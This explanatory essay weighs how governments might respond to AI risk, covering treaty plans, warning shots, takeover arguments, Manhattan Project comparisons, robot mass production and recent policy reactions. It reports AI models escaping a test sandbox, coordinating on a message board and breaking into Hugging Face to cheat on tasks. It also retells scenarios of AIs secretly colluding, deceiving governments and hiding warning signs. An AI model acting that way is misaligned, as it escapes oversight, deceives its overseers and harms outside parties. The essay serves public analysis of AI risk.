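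Kokotajlo explained the plan in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80000_Hours, 2026). In the plan, a US president faces the choice in 2028 or 2029 and makes a deal with China. Both governments forbid the rapid jumps in ability that could follow once AI does most AI research. Companies publish how they train their models, and several companies and countries reach a similar level. Each side can also disable or destroy the datacenters that the other builds after the deal, so that if the deal collapsed, they wouldn't start racing again with far more computing power than before.

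Much of this means stopping an activity, which governments can do quickly. Checking compliance also looks feasible, because the group estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large datacenters that governments could declare to one another. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

Political will is much scarcer. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports slightly lower figures of 3–15% from individual authors, along with their estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Using the lowest and highest of these figures, the chance of a deal that governments both sign and keep working for a decade is:

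0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 2% to 0.20 × 0.52 ≈ 10%

Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. The criticism is fair, though a treaty design can be useful before anyone is ready to sign it. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that a slowdown is workable and could start once politicians are ready, which is compatible with Friedman's objection.

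Kokotajlo offers a reason why leaders might want a deal to limit AI. Nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them, and a president cannot easily use them to become a dictator. AI might endanger the country that owns it and help a president become a dictator, so a government has selfish reasons to limit its own AI that it never had for limiting its own bombs. That would remove part of the difficulty that defeated the Baruch Plan. However, a president who wanted more power at home might resist limits because AI could provide it.

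Leaders would also have to make large, immediate sacrifices. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the construction of AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who compares the race to the Manhattan Project and warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Voters would face upheaval even under Plan A. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15%.

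### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it.

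People in a room filling with smoke look at the others to decide whether there is an emergency, and everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm helps even those who have already noticed the smoke, because everyone hears it at once and knows that it is acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argued that there would be no such alarm for AI. He expected most experts to keep saying that human-level AI was decades away until very shortly before it arrived. He recalled that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew.

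The slow reaction to the Kentucky nightclub fire fits the smoke experiment. But warnings about AI have become more common since 2017. In a 2023 interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (Patel), Shulman said that several leaders of the field were warning of the danger, which made him more hopeful than he might have been ten or twenty years earlier. He still worried that governments would choose whichever experts suited them. For example, an official who cared only about staying ahead of a foreign rival could listen to the scientists who saw no danger.

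### Warning shots that nobody follows up

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument in an answer about warning shots on the If Anyone Builds It website. They write that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. There may be no unmistakable sign of danger while systems are still too weak to do great harm.

People also get used to warning signs they have already seen. Around 2010, some expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By 2025 researchers had seen both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as a collective shrug. The behaviour was rare, the tests were artificial, and the model might have been playing a role. People would then treat a slightly more competent attempt as nothing new. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the Lemoine effect, after a Google engineer who was ridiculed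 for claiming in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Someone raises the alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and the subject is hard to raise again when the facts have changed.

People might draw the wrong lesson even from a clear AI disaster, because it would almost certainly involve a system much weaker than superintelligence. The system's developer could then present a more capable model as the remedy.

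Learning from an accident also requires some understanding of the machine. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify a probable cause because they knew every component of the spacecraft. Six of the seven crews that later set out to land on the Moon succeeded. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI company cannot trace the cause of a model's bad behaviour, so it retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

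They do not rule out that a small disaster could lead to a ban. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had largely no connection to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and saw an opportunity. Officials who wanted to stop superintelligence could use an AI disaster in the same way if they were already in office and had a plan ready, but so could officials who wanted to race to build it. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations of AI's abilities to start a national AI project, and supporters of such a project might be better prepared than supporters of a ban.

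People are also less indifferent to the risks of AI than they were in 2025. Fortune (2026) describes widespread alarm inside and outside the AI companies after an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during a test that July, although much more would have to happen before alarm among experts led to a law.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares can believe both

It may seem odd that the same two people expect leaders to keep a treaty and also expect them to ignore warnings. The beliefs are about different steps:

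chance of a response = chance that leaders grasp the danger in time × chance that they act together if they do

Yudkowsky and Soares think the second probability is high, and that a shock alone would do little to raise the first. They therefore try to persuade people before any disaster happens.

Two forecasters could agree on how likely a response is and still disagree about what to do. Suppose one gives leaders a 10% chance of grasping the danger and a 90% chance of acting together if they do, while another puts these chances at 60% and 15%. Both put the overall chance of a response at 9%. The first should spend money on explaining the danger to leaders, and the second on inspection methods and treaty terms that rivals could trust.

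### Would there be time to respond?

Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, doubts that an AI system could take power by force. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he argues that the system would need goals that led it to seize power and the ability to defeat or deter armed forces, and that people would have to be careless enough to give it the means. He thinks any one of these obstacles could be overcome, but that together they make the worst outcomes improbable.

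His main argument is that armed forces change slowly. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment by hand, and little of it is connected to the internet. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Replacing today's equipment with systems that AI could control would take a long time, "during which the world becomes increasingly attuned to AI risks".

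Multiplying the probabilities of these steps can mislead, though, because the steps are not independent. Five independent steps with even odds would all happen only 3% of the time, but a system capable enough to get past one obstacle would probably do better against the next. War also changes how quickly armies adapt. The US Army still had horses in the 1940s, yet the United States also built the Willow Run bomber plant. Steckler expects the obstacles to hold even under pressure from foreign rivals. The slow growth of American shell production since 2022 supports his view, but Ukraine's production of two million drones a year is evidence against it.

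Shulman raises the more basic problem that people might lose control without noticing. Reports from the AI systems would still be favourable, so governments would keep building datacenters and robots. Years might pass without giving useful warning, because nobody would have good evidence of the danger. Rulers have often misread a quiet population before a revolution, since people who want to overthrow a government have good reason to wait until they think they can win.

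If people did find out, Shulman doubts that they would stay united. A country that was behind in AI might help a hostile system in return for advanced technology, partly for fear that another country would do so if it refused. He compares this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where local groups who resented Aztec rule supplied most of the soldiers, and the Spanish later subjugated them too. Patel finds it hard to believe that any government would be so foolish. Shulman replies that one might hope none would be, but that a system able to bargain better than any human politician could find persuasive arguments and combine them with threats. He adds that people are good at resisting persuasion and that none of these methods is sure to work.

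The Second World War is a closer precedent than the conquest of Mexico. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, then supplied it with oil, grain and metals until the morning Germany invaded in June 1941. Stalin knew that Hitler was dangerous, but he also distrusted Britain and France and wanted to gain time.

Both writers want action well before any confrontation. Shulman thinks the best time to act is while a few identifiable suppliers make the most advanced chips, because no resistance movement could win once people had lost control of their weapons. Steckler wants advocates to concentrate on poorly controlled AI in today's armed forces. Many of the same safeguards would help against a takeover, and officials who dismiss takeover stories might listen to warnings about military AI.

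### Adapting instead of mobilising

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think mobilisation is the wrong model. In 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which treats AI as a powerful technology comparable to electricity or the internet. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says that AI's main effects will take decades and that preparations for catastrophic risks are "on track", though there is still work to do.

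Narayanan and Kapoor write that defence against superintelligence would require humanity "to unite against a common enemy", with central control over AI. They are more worried about people using AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation, and they argue that central control could make those dangers worse by concentrating power and leaving everyone dependent on a few models. They favour resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. For example, email filters stop fraudulent messages whoever wrote them, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not a customer used AI.

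Narayanan and Kapoor also expect small failures to prevent large ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Deception makes this harder because a system might behave well only until it had power. They acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem that AI can help solve.

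History gives this view some support. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down major websites. Software companies responded by improving their updates and testing and by paying people to report flaws, without any national mobilisation. The essay also cites nuclear power. The harm from its accidents was local, so many countries turned against it and no careless race developed. But the essay leaves out military AI, where a race between governments seems most likely.

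A year later, the two authors admitted that governments had neglected resilience. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), published in 2026, blames this partly on how many people have to cooperate. Legislators must provide money, agencies must work together, and hospitals, schools and power companies must improve their own defences. A president acting alone can use emergency powers to restrict AI companies, so that option looks attractive even if it works less well. During the pandemic, the American government's vaccine programme and its handling of masks differed in a similar way.

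Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments which put off this ordinary work may later feel forced into harsher measures. Their own account suggests that a society could fail to adapt and then mobilise badly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version.

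### Who reacts in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, nearly everyone reacts to the danger, but few have any say over what happens. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of the leading company and 60% disapprove, mostly because they fear for their jobs. In October, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo by the company's safety researchers.

| Who | Evidence they have | What they do |
|---|---|---|
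| Safety researchers | Odd test results and warnings from monitoring tools | Ask the company to stop using Agent-4 |
| Public | The leaked memo | Turns further against AI, which 20% now call the country's most important problem |
| Congress | The leaked memo | Orders officials, executives and researchers to testify |
| Foreign governments | The leaked memo | Hold summits that demand a pause |
| White House | The memo and private briefings | Sets up a joint committee with the company |
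| Committee | The researchers' case and the executives' reply | Votes 6–4 to continue |

The White House considers replacing the company's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. In the committee, the chief executive proposes extra training and monitoring that would let work continue at almost full speed. After the vote, quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without removing their cause. Public pressure has led to an oversight body but has not stopped the work. China had shown interest in an arms control treaty in August, but American diplomats had not taken it up.

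Two changed votes would have reversed the decision. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project) recounts the scenario's other ending, in which the company learns that Agent-4 is working against it and shuts it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote the ending that seemed most plausible to them, then worked out what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. The vote therefore reflects their judgement about how such a committee would behave and is not evidence that a real one would do the same.

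### The resistance that other scenarios leave out

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI takes over more of their work. He objects that almost nobody in these accounts fights back, and that every social reaction makes matters worse. English textile workers did fight back, smashing machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. The people whose jobs AI threatens now are often highly skilled, and may be better at organising than they were.

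Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even when bad management was the real cause. Their opposition could in turn lead employees, suppliers and investors who depend on AI to form a bloc to defend it against those it has harmed. Countries with strong welfare systems might avoid much of this conflict, and people who have grown attached to AI companions might take AI's side. The mere expectation of superintelligence could also cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", even if the technology never arrived.

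His criticism applies much less to *AI 2027*, which includes a public backlash, and he thinks its account of Chinese and American rivalry may be closer to reality. He makes a good case that people would resist a gradual loss of power. They might not succeed, since he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. A movement that wanted to protect jobs might also accept a deal on jobs without opposing the most dangerous research.

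### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about which part of the response would take too long. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be recognising the danger, and they expect leaders who accepted it to act. Kokotajlo also worries about the delay in deciding what to do, because convinced leaders would still need a deal that rivals could verify. Steckler thinks there is plenty of warning time, whereas Shulman fears that people would get their first good evidence after they had lost control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a single deadline, since they expect societies to keep repairing the damage as it occurs.

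Some of these claims can be tested. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies that catch a model misbehaving should find the cause, and later models should not show more capable forms of the same fault. The same faults should keep returning after each round of retraining if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Kokotajlo points out that a system that hid its faults well would pass such tests. Steckler's argument depends on how quickly armed forces hand decisions to AI, which outsiders can track at least roughly.

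The disagreement over remedies is harder to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available so that defenders can use it, while a ban on superintelligence requires governments to control who can build it. They also say that AI risk has no useful reference class, which would rule out using past wars and pandemics to calculate the odds of a timely response. Yet they base their own expectations on the history of cars, nuclear power and computer security. Nearly all these writers could support requiring companies to report incidents and disclose more about their models. Such rules would help people recognise the danger sooner if it is real, and would be a fairly small burden if it is not.

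## Could mobilisation make the danger worse?

Recognising the danger from AI sooner would help only if it made people more careful. A government might instead conclude that AI is too powerful to leave to a rival, and mobilise to race that rival. If AI systems managed the factories in such a race, they might be able to use them for their own ends.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

People who want the government to race for more powerful AI usually compare the effort to the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner made this comparison in Situational Awareness (2024) and predicted that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading AI companies to merge their work more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He also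 thought officials would do too little for years and then act suddenly, as they had during COVID-19.

The original project also started slowly. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent Roosevelt a letter about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Months later, an official committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for his research. The United States did not launch a full-scale effort until December 1941. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year.

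In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. They wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacenter companies, and to give the goods those companies need a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill orders for them before any others. The armed services weakened a similar system early in the Second World War by giving too many orders the top rating, so a DX rating for AI would work only if few other projects had one.

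Officials soon adopted the comparison. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. In it, the White House called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

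The Genesis Mission is much smaller than the Manhattan Project, and its stated aim is to double the productivity of American research, not to race to AGI (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025). The order that created it set no budget, as Scientific American reported, and came when the government was making deep cuts to research grants. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American national output, which would be roughly $120 billion today. American technology companies already spend several times that each year on datacenters.

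The official language has since gone further. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Less than a week later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members also include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The government says on a website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win it.

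The United States does not yet have a Manhattan Project for AI, however. Its leading AI companies remain separate, and the government has not taken charge of their research, though it encourages the race between them and speeds up permits for datacenters. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his dated forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

### Why advocates want to race

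The advocates' main argument is that China will build AGI if the United States does not. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that there were risks along the way, but that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His colleague Randall Schriver was more worried about American complacency than about a lack of regulation. Kuiken had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead.

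Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control more seriously, and he wants a government project partly for that reason. He thinks private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, and a rival that stole a finished model would catch up at once. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how the Army solved a similar problem in the 1940s by building secret cities and guarding the laboratories. If its secrets were safe, the United States could give up some of its lead, for instance by delaying a training run for three months when safety tests gave unclear results. It could also offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would manage this well, but he trusts competing startups even less.

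A country with a lead in AI may not use it to slow down. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the oversight committee keeps using a suspect AI system because China is only two months behind. Later the gap widens to three months, and a frightened Chinese government offers large concessions in return for a pause. The AI company's leaders ask the US president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. The story illustrates how a government can find a reason to continue whether its lead is small or growing, though it is not evidence of how real leaders would behave.

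### A rival that was not racing

The United States raced to build the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would get one first, but Germany had dropped out. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. American officials could not have known this, and trying to build the bomb first was a reasonable precaution, but it brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

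The project also continued after its rival, Germany, surrendered in May 1945, and American scientists tested the first bomb that July. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who had left, in late 1944, after concluding that Germany would not build a bomb.

Kuiken's advice to assume the worst about China would have led to the same mistake about Germany. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. China plainly wants to be strong in AI, but that does not mean it has a crash programme for superintelligence. A government that assumes it does may start the race it fears, because its own crash programme would give China a good reason to begin one.

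### Objections to a Manhattan Project for AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI data company Scale AI, want the United States to compete with China in AI, but they oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They expect that such a project would gather the country's best chips and researchers at a desert site, where satellites could see it and missiles could reach it. They think China would attack or sabotage the project rather than accept either permanent American dominance or the risk that the Americans lost control. Aschenbrenner also expects attacks, but he regards defending against them as part of the project.

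Racing could also make officials accept far greater risks. During the Cold War, some Americans said "Better dead than Red", meaning they would rather risk nuclear war than lose to communism. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would similarly accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the summer of 1945, when scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. They say the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

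Several racing countries would increase the danger. Backing several vaccine candidates during the pandemic made it likelier that at least one would succeed, and the same formula gives the chance that at least one of n projects loses control of its AI. If each of three projects has a 10% chance of doing so, and the chances are independent, the total is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 27%

It would be lower if the projects tended to fail for the same reasons, or if the first to finish stopped the others.

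Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead. No power would attempt to dominate, because each would know that its rivals would respond with cyberattacks or even military strikes on its datacenters. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already roughly describes the situation. But governments do not always carry out such attacks. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, though it did strike Iran's in 2025. A government might also mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and start a war over it.

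They also reject a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could check that rivals had stopped. Kokotajlo's Plan A tries to solve the checking problem with inspections, but armed forces would still want those abilities.

Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In her view, a closer look at them shows the US government needs to create "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions.

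Aschenbrenner uses the same concern to argue for a government project, because he does not want a chief executive to command something like a nuclear arsenal. Yet Gibbons's nuclear example shows that moving a weapon into government can still leave it under one person's control. Aschenbrenner recognises part of this problem. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the officials who run its successor.

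An AI race would also have no obvious end, so nobody would know when to end the emergency or return the powers that came with it. A bomb project has a clear test of success, which is whether the bomb explodes. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, instead describes AI as a long effort by a whole society to develop useful tools and spread them. The country that gains most may not be the one that builds the most advanced model first. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, also rejects the comparison with the bomb, and suspects that people choose such analogies because they end reassuringly.

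### A billion robots from car factories

The danger discussed so far comes from governments that stay in charge and take too many risks. The other danger is that AI takes charge of industrial conversion. Superintelligent software could do little in the physical world without hands, and Shulman began his 2023 argument to Patel by noting how few robots there were. Factories then made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, while car makers produced more than 60 million vehicles and took in over $2 trillion.

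Shulman reasoned that if car plants switched to robots and handled the same mass of material, they could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. The arithmetic works if an average car weighs about 1.5 tonnes:

60 million × 1,500 kg ÷ 1 billion = 90 kg per robot

American factories had converted in the 1940s with only human managers, and he expected AI to do better. Even in a modern factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. If AI did that for them, people with no training could work like experts. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would provide billions more hands.

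Shulman then considered how fast a robot industry could copy itself. A company can now spread the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. An industry that doubles in a year has to recover most of that cost in the first year, which might raise its capital costs tenfold. Shulman thought that larger scale, better designs and no longer paying salaries for skilled mental work would roughly offset this increase. He concluded that the number of robots could double in less than a year.

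His calculation gives an upper limit rather than a forecast. It shows that the world already processes enough material for a billion robots, but having enough steel does not enable a car plant to make a robot's joints. Ford, similarly, could not make aircraft engines with its existing machines.

### Conversion five times faster

In *AI 2027*, a superintelligent system called Agent-5 directs the conversion in 2028. Governments waive regulations in special economic zones, investors provide trillions of dollars, and high pay draws in people who have lost their jobs. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most make equipment for more factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

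In *AI 2027*, conversion goes about five times faster than it did in the Second World War. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a "reasonable guess" for a million superintelligences working together, but say they are very uncertain. At that speed, the three years Ford needed to build Willow Run and reach about one bomber an hour would shrink to about seven months. Today even China needs six to nine months just to build a factory when cost is not a constraint.

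A simple formula shows how much would have to change. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI made half of the work ten times faster, the whole conversion would be only 1.8 times faster. To make it five times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 80% of the work, even if that part then took no time.

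The new robot economy in the scenario also doubles in about a year or less. Kokotajlo and colleagues support this with a rough calculation that Tesla's Shanghai factory produces more than its own weight each year. It makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. But an industry that copied itself would also have to make machine tools, chips, power stations and mining equipment. The early zones avoid this problem by buying what they need from the human economy.

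### Robot production with human managers

Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI made a more cautious forecast by assuming that ordinary engineers and managers run everything. They estimate that the world made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In their scenario, production reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, and then robots suddenly become good enough to do most manual work, which creates almost unlimited demand for them.

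| Humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if parts suppliers expand aggressively |
| More than 15 million | Would need things to go unusually well |

Even in the lowest range, output would double every 9 to 12 months for three years, only a little more slowly than American production of military aircraft early in the Second World War. Yet the top of that range, three million, is only 0.3% of Shulman's billion. Reaching a billion from there would take more than five more years at one doubling every eight months, and wartime growth slowed well before factories had doubled their output that many times.

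In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière consider that rate ambitious for the end of 2030. The comparison is loose because the *AI 2027* figure covers robots of various kinds, and the world already made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners.

The main limit on making humanoid robots is the supply of reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Factories make about three million of one important type each year, enough for 500,000 robots at six per robot. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase output 10 to 30 times if demand suddenly rose, because making reducers does not require the clean rooms and extreme precision of chip making.

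| Bottleneck | With human managers | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes and poor coordination | Ford had to replace 7,500 drawings, and the Mesquite shell plant made nothing usable for 22 months | A great deal |
| Staff | 40,000–120,000 factory workers for 10 million humanoids a year | Training time, though workers are not scarce |
| New factories | 6–9 months in China, two years or more in most Western countries | Planning and design, but much less of the building work |
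| Reducers | Enough for 500,000 humanoids a year | Simpler robots that need fewer, but new suppliers still need machines |
| Metals and power | Not estimated | Little until new mines and power stations open |

AI would therefore help most with the errors and disputes that wasted so much time in past conversions. Coaching untrained workers would help less than Shulman suggests, because these robot factories would need far fewer workers than American airframe makers found in 1943. Better software could also make up for simpler hardware. Some robots already do precise work with plain grippers, which use far fewer gears than a human-like hand.

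Intelligence could not make metal cool faster or deliver a machine tool that nobody had built. A superhuman planner might still start more jobs at once and find substitutes for scarce parts, so the human forecast is not an upper limit. Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that build other robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. A fivefold speed-up looks too fast for the first year or two, when people still run most factories and suppliers, but more plausible later, once robots do much of the building.

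### Who would the factories serve?

Car plants made bombers in the 1940s because the government ordered bombers, and would have made something else for a different customer. The government also owned most of the new aircraft factories. Senators could ask why the Willow Run plant was making so few bombers, and production there fell when the government cut its order. Workers had some power too, since they could strike or quit.

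All of these controls could weaken if AI directed the work. In *AI 2027*, officials still approve the important decisions, but they nearly always follow the advice of an AI called Agent-5. Agent-5 tells the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI systems give Beijing the same warning about the United States. The two countries' systems have secretly agreed to help each other against humans. Generals who dislike removing people from military decisions accept it because they believe there is no time. Each government willingly builds the factories to defend itself, so nobody has to seize them.

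Whose purposes a mobilised economy serves depends on who decides what it makes, whether anyone can independently check the reasons for those decisions, and who can still stop it. A government that gets all its information about a rival from an AI that is trying to get more factories built can no longer check the reasons independently, even if a president signs every order. Inspectors from both countries would help, as would human intelligence officers who did not rely on the same AI.

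Cutting off supplies would probably remain a way to stop production after other ways had failed. A young robot industry needs human workers and has to buy metals, chips and electricity from the human economy. Cutting it off becomes harder as robots replace the workers and the industry opens its own mines and power stations. But governments mobilising to race each other would be least willing to interrupt supplies in the early years, when it would be easiest, because each would expect its rival to keep building.

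## How have governments reacted to warnings about AI so far?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil, Smith and colleagues, cites his warning. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

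Three warnings from 2026 also have dates precise enough to measure how long the US government took to react.

| Warning | Early reaction | Later federal action |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's testimony, July 2023 | Executive order after three months | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Anthropic restricts its Mythos model, April 2026 | Officials warn bank chiefs | Voluntary review of new models, June 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, disclosed July 2026 | White House "monitoring" after two days | Senate hearing after ten weeks |
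| An Anthropic researcher resigns, September 2026 | A Senate bill gains support | Talks on the bill stall the same month |

By early December 2026, none of these warnings had led to a federal law that binds the developers of the most powerful models.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. The company gave selected organisations access first so that they could secure their software. According to LeoDex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in Wall Street chief executives to warn them about the risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate. Before this, the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about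 AI and national security, and had mostly tried to override state safety laws.

Policy changed much less than the debate did. Trump was due to sign an order on AI on 21 May, with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June he signed a weaker version without a ceremony. *Trump signs AI order after delay* (Semafor, 2026) reports that this version cut the period for reviewing a new model from 90 days to 30.

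The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds federal agencies, but participation is voluntary for AI developers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their computer defences and to form a clearinghouse that would find and fix software flaws with the help of willing companies. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. This section of the order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence. The order also provides no new money and only asks the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have funds available.

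The order came two months after the warning, which is fast for a government, but CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that concern about Mythos had barely changed the administration's overall approach. PPC Land notes that the new review closely resembles the Biden requirement Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, except that companies can now refuse. Officials went through the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*), by which time a more serious warning had arrived.

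### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

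The models worked as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the break-in, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The agents were trying to cheat on tasks they could not do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among these.

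OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives dates that show how long the company itself took to recognise the problem.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices both kinds of behaviour |
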